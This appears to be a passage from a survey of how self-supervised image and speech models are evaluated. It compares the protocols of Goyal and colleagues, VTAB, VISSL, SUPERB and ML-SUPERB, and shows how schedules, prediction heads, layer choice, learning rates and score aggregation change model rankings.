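The extra training steps raise the supervised model's score by 4.4 points, which is more than the difference between the two models. This is unlikely to be chance, since each figure is an average of five runs with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2. The same thing happens on a smaller scale with VOC07 alone, where Jigsaw's 67.1 is above the supervised model's 66.7 on the default schedule but below its 68.5 on the longer one.

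The effect of the schedule depends on the rest of the protocol, so a correction factor for it would not solve the problem. When Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network, the supervised model scored 76.2 on both schedules on VOC07+12, but the longer schedule raised its score by 1.4 points on VOC07.

That VOC07 comparison also bears on a headline result from Goyal and colleagues, who wrote that their Jigsaw model "matches the performance" of the supervised one in detection with full fine-tuning. Jigsaw scored 69.2 on a longer schedule than the default. The supervised model scored 69.1 on the default schedule and 70.5 on the longer one. The claimed match therefore depends on comparing different schedules. When both models use the longer schedule, Jigsaw trails by 1.3 points, several times the uncertainty from random variation between runs.

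### One pretext task on different networks

Entrants given a shared set of tasks can still use different network architectures. In *Revisiting Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (early 2019), Kolesnikov, Zhai and Beyer of Google Brain measured how much this matters. They trained six architectures on four older pretext tasks and tested each resulting model with a linear classifier on ImageNet. Besides Jigsaw, the tasks were Rotation (predicting how many quarter turns an image has been given), Exemplar (identifying which distorted images come from the same original) and relative patch location (predicting where one patch lies relative to another). The table shows three of the architectures at twice their standard width.

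| Accuracy on ImageNet, in % | RevNet50 | ResNet50 v2 | ResNet50 v1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 50.4 | 47.5 | 43.4 |
| Exemplar | 45.6 | 45.7 | 46.9 |
| Relative patch location | 45.0 | 46.7 | 50.5 |
| Jigsaw | 43.7 | 41.3 | 45.4 |

Rotation is the best of the four on RevNet50 and the worst on ResNet50 v1. The rank correlation between those two columns is −0.4, so the order on one network is, if anything, a misleading guide to the order on the other. The networks are closely related, and the two versions of ResNet50 differ mainly in the order of operations inside each block. Such differences hardly matter in supervised training, where RevNet50, ResNet50 v2 and an older design called VGG19 all reach between 74% and 76% on ImageNet. With Rotation, VGG19 never got above 23%.

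The question of which pretext task is best therefore has no single answer, and comparisons across years are less reliable. Relative patch location dates from 2015, and the best earlier result that Kolesnikov and colleagues cite for it is 36.2%. On a well-chosen, wider network it reached 51.4%, more than any self-supervised method in earlier papers. Someone who compared the old score with that of a newer method on a newer network would have credited the newer pretext task with gains that came from better architectures.

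Part of the 15-point rise may, however, come from how the models were tested. Kolesnikov and colleagues found that a linear classifier's accuracy kept improving for about 500 passes over the training images and depended heavily on when they first lowered the learning rate. Goyal and colleagues used a recipe from earlier work that makes about 28 passes over ImageNet. When they listed a score from Kolesnikov's group beside their own, they noted that it involved 10 to 20 times more classifier training and a different validation set. Kolesnikov and colleagues concluded that papers need to report the optimisation settings.

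The length of the representation also affects a linear classifier's accuracy. When Kolesnikov and colleagues enlarged only the final layer of a narrow Rotation network, from 512 numbers to several thousand, its accuracy rose from 31% to 43%. In the bird-app example, a developer who compared two pretrained models with linear heads would partly be comparing how many numbers each model outputs.

Kolesnikov and colleagues replaced the linear head with a small neural network, which can use features that a linear classifier misses. Scores rose only marginally, and the order of the models mostly stayed the same. The models' order on Places205 was also consistent with their order on ImageNet. They judged the linear head adequate for evaluation, although both heads they tried sat on frozen networks.

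### Frozen features or fine-tuning

All three researchers behind that verdict soon helped to qualify it. In *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark*, Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues (2019) objected that common protocols were too constrained or used too narrow a range of images. Their benchmark, VTAB, has 19 tasks in three groups. The natural group uses ordinary photographs, such as flowers and pets, and the specialised group uses satellite and medical images. The structured group covers the layout of a scene, with tasks such as counting objects or estimating the distance to the nearest vehicle.

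VTAB turns every task into classification, even estimating distance, so that the same code and search over settings work for all of them. In its main version, each task has 1,000 labelled examples, and researchers can use 800 for training and 200 for choosing settings. They may not pretrain on any of the evaluation tasks, even on unlabelled images, which addresses Goyal and colleagues' objection to ImageNet. This rule is easy to follow when pretraining on ImageNet but much harder to check for a model pretrained on billions of web images.

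Entrants may adapt their models in any way. In their study of 18 methods, Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights and kept the pretraining images and, as far as possible, the architecture the same. They then repeated the evaluation with frozen networks and linear heads. The average score of a supervised ImageNet model dropped from 65.6% to 57.3%, but not every model dropped equally, so some rankings changed. With linear heads, the discriminator of BigGAN, an image generator, beat both Jigsaw and relative patch location, while with fine-tuning both pretext tasks did significantly better than the discriminator. Models pretrained with self-supervision and a tenth of ImageNet's labels were 4 to 5 points behind the fully supervised model when both were evaluated with linear heads, and 1 or 2 points behind when both were fine-tuned.

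Zhai and colleagues compared the two rankings on each task and found a low rank correlation on many of them, especially the specialised and structured tasks. They concluded that linear evaluation poorly predicts how well a model learns from few labels, and that practitioners would use it only if their infrastructure required it.

This contradicts Goyal and colleagues less than it seems to. They wanted to know what information a network had already extracted from unlabelled pictures, which is harder to measure after fine-tuning. Zhai and colleagues wanted to know how good a classifier could be when built from a pretrained network and 1,000 labels, and freezing the network would limit that classifier unnecessarily. The bird-app developer, who has 5,000 labelled pictures and can retrain the model, should look at the fine-tuned scores. The linear scores would be more relevant if the developer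 wanted one frozen network to serve a dozen apps.

VTAB also provides good evidence about tuning budgets. In the small search, Zhai and colleagues tried four settings per task (two learning rates, each with two schedules). In the large search, they also varied the optimiser, batch size and preprocessing, and allowed longer training and larger images.

| Mean accuracy on 19 tasks with 1,000 labels each, in % | Small search | Large search |
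|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 42.1 | 59.2 |
| Supervised on ImageNet | 65.6 | 71.2 |
| Supervised on ImageNet plus Rotation | 67.5 | 71.5 |

The large search raised the score of the network without pretraining by 17.1 points and that of the supervised one by 5.6, so the apparent benefit of supervised pretraining shrank from 23.5 points to 12.0. Supervision plus Rotation was the best of all 18 methods in the small search, but supervision plus Exemplar was best in the large one, with 72.7%. Giving every method the same search budget removes one unfair advantage, but the size of that budget still affects the result.

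Averaging scores caused trouble for GLUE but did little harm to VTAB. Zhai and colleagues tried seven other ways of combining the 19 scores, including the geometric mean and the average rank, and the resulting rankings all had a rank correlation above 0.87 with the ranking by simple average. One likely reason is that VTAB uses the same metric, accuracy, for every task.

### From benchmark code to VISSL

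Goyal and colleagues published their evaluation code in May 2019 as the FAIR Self-Supervision Benchmark. FAIR (2019) said its goal was to standardise how visual representations are evaluated. The code could test Caffe2 and PyTorch models. It also included ImageNet classification and full fine-tuning, which the paper had set aside, as "legacy tasks". Another Facebook group, with some of the same members, began a second toolkit that year, *FAIR SSLIME*. Bhooshan, Misra and colleagues (2019) planned for it to cover images, video, audio and text, but it supported only the Rotation task when they stopped work on it.

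FAIR replaced both with VISSL, a library written from scratch in PyTorch. Facebook AI (2021) announced its release on 4 March 2021 together with SEER, the model pretrained on a billion images, which its researchers had developed with the library. The paper on SUPERB, the speech leaderboard, also mentions VISSL but cites the 2019 paper for it. The nine-task suite in that 2019 paper is related to the later library but distinct from it.

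The library covers more of the process than its predecessor did. According to its official description, VISSL implements more than a dozen pretraining methods, from Jigsaw to DINO, and includes the weights of over 60 pretrained models and code for many evaluations. Researchers describe each run in a configuration file that other groups can reuse. They can thus pretrain two methods with the same architecture, data and code before comparing them, which neither GLUE nor the nine-task suite required.

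VISSL offers a much wider range of evaluations than the paper it grew from. Its benchmarks include linear classification on ImageNet and full fine-tuning, both of which Goyal and colleagues had left out on principle, as well as nearest neighbours and training with 1% or 10% of ImageNet's labels. In March 2021, FAIR added most of the datasets from VTAB. This range helps researchers reproduce an older paper's numbers, but it also means that readers can't tell which protocol was used from the phrase "evaluated with VISSL" alone.

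According to VISSL's *Benchmark task* page, most self-supervised methods use their own training settings for object detection on VOC07+12. The page supplies one configuration for the results of Goyal and colleagues and another for those of MoCo v2, a later model. On VOC07, users who want to reproduce the published results of a method called PIRL need a different learning rate and warm-up period. For COCO, a larger dataset, the page encourages users to choose settings that suit their needs. Two groups can therefore use the same library, task and dataset and still publish scores that aren't comparable, though readers can find the difference if both groups name their configuration files.

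A submission leaderboard would have prevented this, but VISSL was never one. Its users ran the evaluations on their own machines with visible test labels, and nobody checked the results or required a particular head. FAIR published baseline scores for its collection of models, but outside researchers did not have to follow the same procedure. Zhai and colleagues mention a 2019 Facebook self-supervision challenge that came closer to a fixed contest. It had four tasks on two datasets and required a shallow network on top of a frozen one. VTAB had a web page for tracking progress, but entrants could adapt models as they liked.

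FAIR no longer develops VISSL, although it had promised to maintain it actively. The last substantial entries in the library's news list, including the release of a SEER model with 10 billion parameters, date from February 2022. According to repository data for FAIR's *VISSL* (2020), the code last changed in March 2024, and the repository is now archived, so people can copy the code but not contribute to it. The old configurations are still useful for reproducing results from 2019 to 2022, but other groups have to add newer models and heads themselves, and they may do so in different ways.

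### Recent practice

No single protocol has become standard since then. Recent papers evaluate image models with nearest neighbours, linear heads, attention heads and full fine-tuning, often using several of these in the same paper, as *Attention, Please!* did for MAE and DINO. Fan and colleagues judged their large models mainly by how well they helped to answer questions about pictures, which none of the 2019 benchmarks tested.

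Reporting several protocols is an improvement because readers can see when a lead depends on the head, as DINO's lead over MAE does. Marks and colleagues' finding in favour of linear probing is compatible with VTAB's low correlations. They looked for the ImageNet score that best predicts performance elsewhere, whereas Zhai and colleagues ran both procedures on the same task and checked whether they ranked the models in the same order. A linear score can be the best available predictor across many datasets and still rank models incorrectly on satellite images.

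Terminology also makes models harder to compare. In *Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, Munia, Nayla and colleagues (2026) tested eight self-supervised methods on eleven datasets, from everyday photographs to chest X-rays and pictures of disasters. They compared what they call pretraining followed by fine-tuning, in which the network learns from unlabelled pictures and then from labelled ones, with joint training, in which it learns from both at once. They found that joint training often did as well or better, particularly with few labels, but that the two-stage approach was more reliable in some specialised domains.

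But their "fine-tuning" is mostly what other papers call frozen evaluation. For classification, they froze the pretrained network and trained a linear layer on it, and for predicting image quality they trained a small regression head. For object detection, they transferred the weights into a detector and fine-tuned that. In joint training, the labels changed the weights of the whole network. On the classification tasks, the two approaches therefore differ both in the order of training and in whether the labels can change the network's weights. The second difference alone can have a large effect. In VTAB, with 1,000 labels per task, the supervised model scored 8.3 points higher with all its weights fine-tuned than with only a linear head trained. Munia and colleagues could separate the two effects by adding a third condition, in which they pretrain the network and then let the labels update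 all of its weights.

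## Speech models: from incompatible tests to the SUPERB leaderboard

Papers on pretrained speech models varied more in their prediction heads, fine-tuning methods and tasks than papers on text or images, which had benchmarks such as GLUE and VTAB, according to *SUPERB @ SLT 2022* (Feng, Dong and colleagues, 2022). *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives APC, TERA and wav2vec 2.0 as examples. Each model's developers tested it in a different way, so users could hardly tell which was best for their task.

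### Three models, three kinds of test

APC learns by predicting what a recording will sound like a fraction of a second later. In *An Unsupervised Autoregressive Model for Speech Representation Learning*, Chung, Hsu and colleagues (2019) froze the model and trained a linear classifier on top of it to identify the phoneme (a basic unit of sound, such as the "b" in "bat") in each 25-millisecond frame of audio. On sentences read from the *Wall Street Journal*, the best of 24 versions of APC mislabelled 33.5% of frames. The error rate was 50.0% for a linear classifier on a standard spectrogram and 42.1% for one on the best version of CPC, a rival model. Chung and colleagues gave both models the same input features, so this is good evidence that APC makes phonemes easier for a linear classifier to identify. But they didn't measure how well a system built on APC transcribes words.

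Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, measured how well a pretrained model recognises speech after fine-tuning. During pretraining, the model hides parts of a recording and learns to pick out the right content for each gap from among decoys. They then added an output layer that predicts letters and fine-tuned the model on transcribed audiobooks from the LibriSpeech collection, updating all the pretrained weights except those in the first block of layers, which processes the raw sound. They reported the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. On the cleaner of LibriSpeech's two test sets, the large version had a word error rate of 1.8% when fine-tuned on 960 hours of transcribed speech and 4.8% when fine-tuned on only ten minutes. These results don't show what the model had learned about phonemes or speakers before fine-tuning.

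TERA learns to restore recordings in which some moments or frequencies are missing or noisy. In *TERA*, Liu, Li and Lee (2020) used it in a hybrid speech recogniser, an older design in which a neural network scores the sounds and a separate statistical model assembles them into words. With 100 hours of transcribed speech and frozen TERA features, the system had a word error rate of 8.31%, compared with 8.63% for the best hand-designed features. The rest of the system stayed the same, so the small gain probably came from TERA.

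| | APC | TERA | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained weights | frozen | frozen or fine-tuned | mostly fine-tuned |
| System on top | linear classifier | hybrid recogniser | output layer and language model |
| Labelled data | *Wall Street Journal* readings | 100 hours of LibriSpeech | ten minutes to 960 hours of LibriSpeech |
| Best result | 33.5% of frames wrong | 5.8% of words wrong | 1.8% of words wrong |

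APC's result can't be compared with the other two because it uses a different unit of error and different recordings. TERA and wav2vec 2.0 at least share a test set. The closest match is the large TERA and the base version of wav2vec 2.0, which have 85 and 95 million parameters. Both were pretrained on the same 960 hours of audio and fine-tuned on 100 hours of transcribed speech. TERA's word error rate was 5.8% and wav2vec 2.0's was 3.4%. Model size doesn't explain the gap, since the two are similar in size, but the recognition systems still differed.

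The language model, which helps a recogniser favour likely word sequences, can also have a large effect on error rates. When Baevski and colleagues replaced a simple language model with a stronger one, their base model's error rate fell from 3.4% to 2.6%. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that differences in language models made it hard to draw conclusions from published error rates.

Liu and colleagues also tested TERA and eight other models themselves, with every pretrained model frozen and a classifier on its last layer. The order changed, and wav2vec 2.0 came last among the pretrained models. A linear classifier on its features identified 56.4% of LibriSpeech's phoneme frames correctly, compared with 72.8% for APC and 74.1% for TERA. They suggested that large models might be good starting points for fine-tuning but poor sources of frozen features. Later results from SUPERB suggest that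 the choice of layer explains the difference instead.

### Ten tasks, later fifteen

Yang, Chi and colleagues (2021) introduced a common test in *SUPERB* (Speech processing Universal PERformance Benchmark). The group came mainly from universities in Taiwan and the United States, with members at Facebook and Amazon. Earlier speech benchmarks had either avoided training on downstream tasks or left out tasks such as speech recognition. SUPERB started with ten tasks, and Tsai, Chang and colleagues (2022) added five harder ones in *SUPERB-SG*.

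| Task | Since | Data | Prediction head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoneme recognition | 2021 | LibriSpeech | linear |
| Speech recognition | 2021 | LibriSpeech | two-layer recurrent network |
| Keyword spotting | 2021 | Speech Commands | linear |
| Finding a spoken query in recordings | 2021 | QUESST 2014 | none (direct matching) |
| Speaker identification: which known speaker is this? | 2021 | VoxCeleb1 | linear |
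| Speaker verification: are these the same person? | 2021 | VoxCeleb1 | x-vector network |
| Speaker diarization: who speaks when? | 2021 | LibriMix | one-layer recurrent network |
| Intent classification: what does the command ask for? | 2021 | Fluent Speech Commands | linear |
| Slot filling: which details does the request contain? | 2021 | Audio SNIPS | two-layer recurrent network |
| Emotion recognition | 2021 | IEMOCAP | linear |
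| Translation from English speech to German text | 2022 | CoVoST 2 | small Transformer |
| Recognition of other languages and casual speech | 2022 | Common Voice, Santa Barbara Corpus | two-layer recurrent network |
| Voice conversion: same words, another voice | 2022 | VCC2020 | speech synthesiser |
| Separating two speakers | 2022 | LibriMix | three-layer recurrent network |
| Removing background noise | 2022 | Voicebank-DEMAND | three-layer recurrent network |

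The organisers picked tasks that were popular at Interspeech 2020, a large speech conference. They mostly kept the usual metrics and splits so that specialists could compare the results with those of conventional systems. They also wanted data that anyone could obtain. Phoneme recognition is usually tested on the TIMIT dataset, which isn't free, so they used LibriSpeech instead, even though this meant the results couldn't be compared with earlier phoneme results.

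### A frozen model and all of its layers

To score a model on a SUPERB task, a researcher runs the recordings through the model without changing its weights. Each layer produces a vector for each short stretch of sound. The researcher combines the layers' vectors into one sequence, trains the task's prediction head on that sequence, and computes the metric on the test set.

The organisers froze the models mainly to save money. Fine-tuning the large wav2vec 2.0 with its official recipe takes four to eight GPUs (the processors used to train neural networks), and an entrant would have to repeat this for every task. SUPERB's recipes need only one GPU. Freezing also fits the organisers' intended use, in which a single stored model serves many applications. They planned a second track for fine-tuned models and other approaches.

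Earlier frozen evaluations had usually taken the last layer. SUPERB instead uses a weighted sum of all L layers:

h̃ₜ = Σ αₗ · hₜ,ₗ, where every αₗ ≥ 0 and Σ αₗ = 1

Here hₜ,ₗ is the vector from layer l at time t, and αₗ is the weight of that layer. The weights are learned together with the head, separately for each task, and a 12-layer model needs only 12 of them per task. The organisers had seen in research on BERT that different layers hold different kinds of information, and they expected the same of speech models.

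Every model gets the same head for a given task. The heads were meant to be light so that a good score would reflect the pretrained model rather than the training on top of it, but some are light only compared with the largest models. The recurrent head used for other languages and casual speech has about 53 million parameters, more than twice as many as the version of TERA on the leaderboard. Tsai and colleagues roughly halved and doubled the size of the heads on three tasks and found almost the same ranking each time, although a later experiment with different kinds of heads changed the ranking.

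The learning rate is the main setting that researchers may tune. For each combination of model and task, they try seven values from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁷ and keep the best, so every model gets the same small amount of tuning. For speech recognition, SUPERB reports word error rates with and without one standard language model, which removes the ambiguity in the comparison between TERA and wav2vec 2.0.

SUPERB's rules control more of the protocol than GLUE's did, since GLUE let entrants choose their own heads and fine-tune as they liked. But researchers run SUPERB's public tasks on their own machines, and the test labels are also public, so the comparison is fair only if entrants follow the rules.

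### Gains over filterbanks

The 2021 paper compares 14 self-supervised models against filterbank features, a long-established way of describing sound by its energy in a few dozen frequency bands. The table shows some of its results and two of the tasks from 2022.

| | Filterbanks | APC | TERA | wav2vec 2.0 Base | HuBERT Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoneme recognition (% error) | 82.01 | 41.98 | 49.17 | 5.74 | 3.53 |
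| Speech recognition, no language model (% error) | 23.18 | 21.28 | 18.17 | 6.43 | 3.62 |
| Keyword spotting (% correct) | 8.63 | 91.01 | 89.48 | 96.23 | 95.29 |
| Speaker verification (% error) | 9.56 | 8.56 | 15.89 | 6.02 | 5.98 |
| Speaker diarization (% error) | 10.05 | 10.53 | 9.96 | 6.08 | 5.75 |
| Translation (BLEU, higher is better) | 2.32 | 5.95 | 5.66 | 14.81 | 20.01 |
| Noise removal (PESQ, higher is better) | 2.55 | 2.56 | 2.54 | 2.55 | 2.64 |

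The three models from the earlier papers can now be compared. The base version of wav2vec 2.0 far outperforms APC and TERA on most of these tasks, even with its weights frozen. APC beats TERA at recognising phonemes and verifying speakers, while TERA is better at transcribing words. HuBERT, which learns to predict which cluster of similar sounds each masked stretch of audio belongs to, did best overall in 2021.

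The linear head exaggerates some of the gains over filterbanks. With it, filterbanks score 8.63% on keyword spotting, about what guessing among 12 classes would give. When Liu and colleagues used a small neural network with two hidden layers on the same collection of keywords, filterbanks reached 86.0%. Their version of the features contained some extra information, but a plain spectrogram still reached 72.4%. Filterbanks therefore do contain information that identifies keywords, but self-supervised models make it much easier for a linear head to use. On tasks with stronger heads, such as speech recognition, filterbanks did respectably and beat one of the 14 models.

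Many of the early models also did worse than filterbanks on speaker tasks. Five of the 14, including TERA, did worse on speaker verification, and four did worse on diarization. The newer models closed these gaps, but noise removal and speaker separation remained difficult. On noise removal, all the models tested in 2022 scored between 2.47 and 2.64, while filterbanks scored 2.55. On separation, five models did worse than filterbanks.

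By 2024, SUPERB covered 33 models, 14 of them submitted by the community. About half beat filterbanks on every task, and most of the others fell short on one to three. Yang and colleagues found that the large version of WavLM, a Microsoft model, came close to or beat the best conventional systems on eight tasks, including speech recognition and translation. No self-supervised model came near the best specialised systems for noise removal and separation. One possible reason is that the leading self-supervised models produce one vector every 20 milliseconds, while the specialised systems usually work in steps of less than 10.

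No single model led on every task. Voice conversion, which requires the system to keep the words and discard the original speaker's voice, is an exception to WavLM's success. Data2vec Base identifies speakers less accurately than WavLM Base (70.2% against 84.5%), but its converted speech is closer to the target recordings.

The choice of data probably favours the self-supervised models somewhat. Most of them were trained on LibriSpeech or other English audiobooks, and SUPERB tests phoneme and speech recognition on LibriSpeech. Goyal and colleagues had left ImageNet out of their image benchmark for a similar reason. The tasks added in 2022 go beyond audiobooks. HuBERT Large has a word error rate of 3.6% on LibriSpeech, but an average error of 44.1% on Spanish, Mandarin, Arabic and casual English conversation. The increase is partly because the heads for these tests had less labelled data,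 11 to 31 hours instead of 100.

### The last layer can mislead

In 2024, Yang and colleagues compared the weighted sum with the older practice of using only the last layer. Their results show how much the evaluation of a frozen model can depend on which layers the head uses.

| | Phoneme error, last layer | Phoneme error, all layers | Speakers identified, last layer | Speakers identified, all layers |
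|---|---|---|---|---|
| APC | 41.85% | 41.98% | 59.79% | 60.42% |
| TERA | 47.53% | 49.17% | 58.67% | 57.57% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 28.37% | 5.74% | 45.62% | 75.18% |
| HuBERT Base | 6.85% | 5.41% | 64.84% | 81.42% |

On phoneme recognition, HuBERT Base leads wav2vec 2.0 Base by 21.5 points when the prediction head uses only the last layer, but by 0.3 points when it uses all of them. The last-layer comparison is misleading because wav2vec 2.0 had learned nearly as much about phonemes, but the information was in other layers. On speaker identification, wav2vec 2.0 trails both APC and TERA by at least 13 points with the last layer but leads both by at least 14 with all layers.

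This probably explains why wav2vec 2.0 did poorly in Liu and colleagues' comparison. They had tried a weighted sum of layers on TERA, APC and a predecessor of wav2vec 2.0, and because the last layer received the largest weight, they used the last layer for every model. But Yang and colleagues found that the last layer of the large wav2vec 2.0 contains no useful information for the tasks they examined. Large models can provide good frozen features if the head can use the right layers.

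Yang and colleagues also tested layers one at a time. Early layers were most useful for removing noise, middle layers for identifying speakers and later layers for recognising phonemes. A test that allows only one layer for all tasks would therefore underrate almost any model on some of them.

The learned weights are an unreliable guide to which layers matter, although Liu and colleagues used them that way. Yang and colleagues compared the weights with the scores of the individual layers and found a rank correlation of 0.71 for noise removal, but only between 0.37 and 0.49 for phonemes, speakers and emotions, and −0.69 for voice conversion. One reason is that a layer whose values are very small may need a large weight to bring them up to the scale of the other layers.

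The weighted sum isn't always the best way to use a model. For voice conversion, the best single layer beat it in every model tested, because including layers that identify the speaker carries some of the original voice into the output. Yang and colleagues recommend testing the layers separately for that task. They kept the weighted sum as the default elsewhere because it needs only one training run and single layers did better only for some models and tasks.

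### One learning rate can pick the wrong winner

If the learning rate is too low, the head may not learn enough, and if it's too high, training can break down. Yang and colleagues showed that the ranking on speaker identification changes with the learning rate.

| Speakers identified, in % | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ (default) | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | failed | 74.28 | 75.18 | 66.72 | 75.18 |
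| HuBERT Base | 81.42 | 81.01 | 70.09 | 67.37 | 81.42 |

At a learning rate of 10⁻³, wav2vec 2.0 leads HuBERT by 5.1 points. HuBERT leads by 0.7 points at the default rate in SUPERB's software, and by 6.2 when each model uses its best rate. The best rate for HuBERT Base makes training fail for wav2vec 2.0 Base and for the large versions of both models.

Using the same learning rate for every model would favour one of them here, because their representations have different scales and the same step size affects them differently. This is a reason to run the same search for each model's learning rate rather than fix one value for all. Marks and colleagues instead gave each image model one typical configuration per protocol, which takes less compute but could produce this kind of error.

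HuBERT Base did best at the highest learning rate in SUPERB's search, so a higher one might have been better. The gain would probably be small, because its scores at 10⁻¹ and 10⁻² differ by only 0.4 points.

### Statistical ties

A leaderboard ranks models even if their scores are almost identical. Yang and colleagues therefore ran significance tests on the large versions of HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0, data2vec and WavLM. For each pair of models and each task, they computed a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

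On speaker diarization, WavLM has an error rate of 3.24%, significantly lower than data2vec (5.53%), wav2vec 2.0 (5.62%) and HuBERT (5.75%). The differences among the other three are not significant.

| Pair | Difference in diarization error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| data2vec and wav2vec 2.0 | 0.09 points | 0.541 |
| wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT | 0.13 points | 0.157 |
| data2vec and HuBERT | 0.22 points | 0.051 |

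Yang and colleagues call the three models statistically equal, which is a little too strong, especially for the last pair, whose difference narrowly misses the threshold. The data can't establish an order among the three, but small differences may still exist.

A small gap between two models can be statistically significant when a larger one isn't. In the search for spoken queries, data2vec's 1.22-point lead over wav2vec 2.0 is significant, but wav2vec 2.0's 1.53-point lead over HuBERT isn't. In noise removal, even tiny differences are significant because they're consistent from one recording to the next. Most of the differences among the four models were significant, and the exceptions were most common in speaker verification and diarization.

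These tests cover only one source of chance, the selection of test recordings. Starting a head from different random weights can also change the score, as BERT's restarts on GLUE showed. Tsai and colleagues ran each of their SUPERB experiments only once. The 33 models also form 528 pairs for each task, so if all the models were equally good, about 26 pairs would still appear to differ at the 0.05 threshold.

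Harder conditions can separate models that tie on the standard test. WavLM and HuBERT recognise phonemes about equally well when the head is trained on 100 hours of labelled speech. HuBERT is better with one hour or ten minutes, and WavLM is better when the recordings contain noise or echoes. For speaker identification and emotion recognition, the models ranked in the same order under these conditions as on the standard test.

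### A hidden test set

Because SUPERB's data are public, researchers can tune new models until the models do well on those recordings. For a challenge in 2022, Feng and colleagues commissioned new recordings of 60 speakers and built private versions of ten tasks. Entrants couldn't download this data. They submitted their pretrained models, and the organisers extracted the representations, trained the heads and tried several learning rates. The organisers therefore controlled everything except pretraining. This hidden-set track received nine submissions, and five went to a public track, in which entrants could tune and fine-tune their models as they wished.

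The leading models kept their overall order. WavLM Large, which the organisers added for comparison, did best on the new recordings, as it had on most of the public tasks. But on the hidden version of speaker identification, wav2vec 2.0 Base beat HuBERT Base by 75.6% to 70.3%, whereas HuBERT Base leads by six points on the public version. The new speakers or the tuning may explain the reversal. Feng and colleagues tried only a subset of the possible learning rates on each task. If they left out the high rates that suit HuBERT Base, its score would have been lower, as it is at a learning rate of 10⁻³ on the public data.

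The challenge also introduced an overall score. GLUE had averaged raw scores, which gave more influence to tasks whose metrics vary widely. Feng and colleagues first rescaled each metric so that filterbanks score 0 and the best model on the leaderboard in October 2021 scores 1:

score(u) = (1000/|T|) · Σₜ (1/|Iₜ|) · Σᵢ [sₜ,ᵢ(u) − sₜ,ᵢ(baseline)] / [sₜ,ᵢ(best) − sₜ,ᵢ(baseline)]

Here u is the model, T the set of tasks, Iₜ the set of metrics for task t, and s the score on one metric. The organisers reasoned that a small improvement should count for more on a task where the best model is barely ahead of the baseline. This makes sense if such tasks are hard, but if the metric doesn't vary much, the formula can make a trivial difference decisive.

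In noise removal, for example, filterbanks score 1.5300 on PESQ, one of the task's two metrics, and the best earlier model scores 1.5694. Although PESQ makes up only half of the task's score, a difference of 0.04 counts as much as 16 percentage points of speaker identification accuracy. A submission called MelHuBERT-10ms scored 1.6236.

| Points towards the overall score | wav2vec 2.0 Base | MelHuBERT-10ms |
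|---|---|---|
| Noise removal | −6 | 156 |
| The other nine tasks | 588 | 475 |
| Overall score (rounded) | 582 | 630 |

MelHuBERT-10ms ranks higher overall, although wav2vec 2.0 Base is better on six of the ten tasks and well ahead overall when one task is left out. Rescaling thus gives too much weight to tasks with a narrow range of scores, whereas GLUE gave too much to tasks with a wide range.

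Feng and colleagues also recorded each model's size and how much computation it needs, because they were concerned that researchers were improving scores mainly by making models larger. DistilHuBERT, a compressed version of HuBERT Base, has 27 million parameters instead of 95 million and needs about half the computation. Its overall score is lower, at 617 compared with 784, but someone who wants to run a model on a phone might still prefer it.

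The challenge didn't restrict pretraining data, which strongly affected scores. WavLM Base and WavLM Base+ have the same size and architecture, but WavLM Base scored 889 after pretraining on 960 hours of audio, while WavLM Base+ scored 1,027 after pretraining on 94,000 hours. That 138-point difference is larger than the one between WavLM Base and HuBERT Base, which use the same 960 hours but different pretraining methods.

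### More languages and looser rules

Most of SUPERB is in English. *ML-SUPERB* (2023) extended the approach to 143 languages, testing models on transcribing speech and identifying its language. It kept the model frozen, as SUPERB did, and used one small two-layer head. A challenge that year drew 12 model submissions and eight submissions of new language data. The challenge's report, *Findings of the 2023 ML-SUPERB Challenge* (2023), says researchers had widely adopted the original SUPERB.

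A year later, some of the same researchers relaxed the rules in *ML-SUPERB 2.0* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024). They argued that a single fixed head could distort the ranking and that people who build real systems often choose other designs. The new benchmark allowed larger heads and several kinds of fine-tuning, with at most 100 million trained parameters. It also included models pretrained on transcribed speech, such as OpenAI's Whisper.

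Their results for XLS-R and MMS, two multilingual models of about the same size, support the objection. The table gives the character error rate averaged over the languages. This measure is like the word error rate but counts letters instead of words.

| Character error rate, in % | XLS-R | MMS |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, original small head | 24.8 | 24.7 |
| Frozen, larger head (E-Branchformer) | 18.2 | 20.4 |
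| Middle layers fine-tuned | 18.5 | 15.5 |
| All layers fine-tuned (beyond the parameter limit) | 15.8 | 27.4 |

The two models tie under the original protocol. XLS-R is better with the larger head, and MMS is better when its middle layers are fine-tuned. MMS reached 15.9% when Shi and colleagues fine-tuned all its layers with a different head and training objective, so the 27.4% in the last row probably reflects a training run that went badly and should carry less weight. Even without that row, which model is better depends on how it will be used.

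Averages over many languages can also hide failures, so Shi and colleagues report each system's error rate on its worst language. The MMS system with an average error rate of 15.5% gets 62.7% of characters wrong in its worst language, which would make those transcripts nearly useless.

*The ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge* (2025) moved further from comparing pretrained models by leaving the design of the systems to the entrants. It tested the systems on more than 200 languages, accents and dialects through an online server. All five submissions beat the organisers' baselines. The best one raised language identification accuracy by 23 percentage points on the general test set and lowered the character error rate by 18.

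*TalTech Systems for the Interspeech 2025 ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge* (2025) describes the winning entry, from Tallinn University of Technology. The system first identifies the language and then passes the recording to whichever recogniser works best for that language, usually an existing one. This is a sensible way to build a product, but the system's rank doesn't indicate which pretraining method is better. The team noted that the challenge had shifted its focus from speech representations to complete recognition systems.

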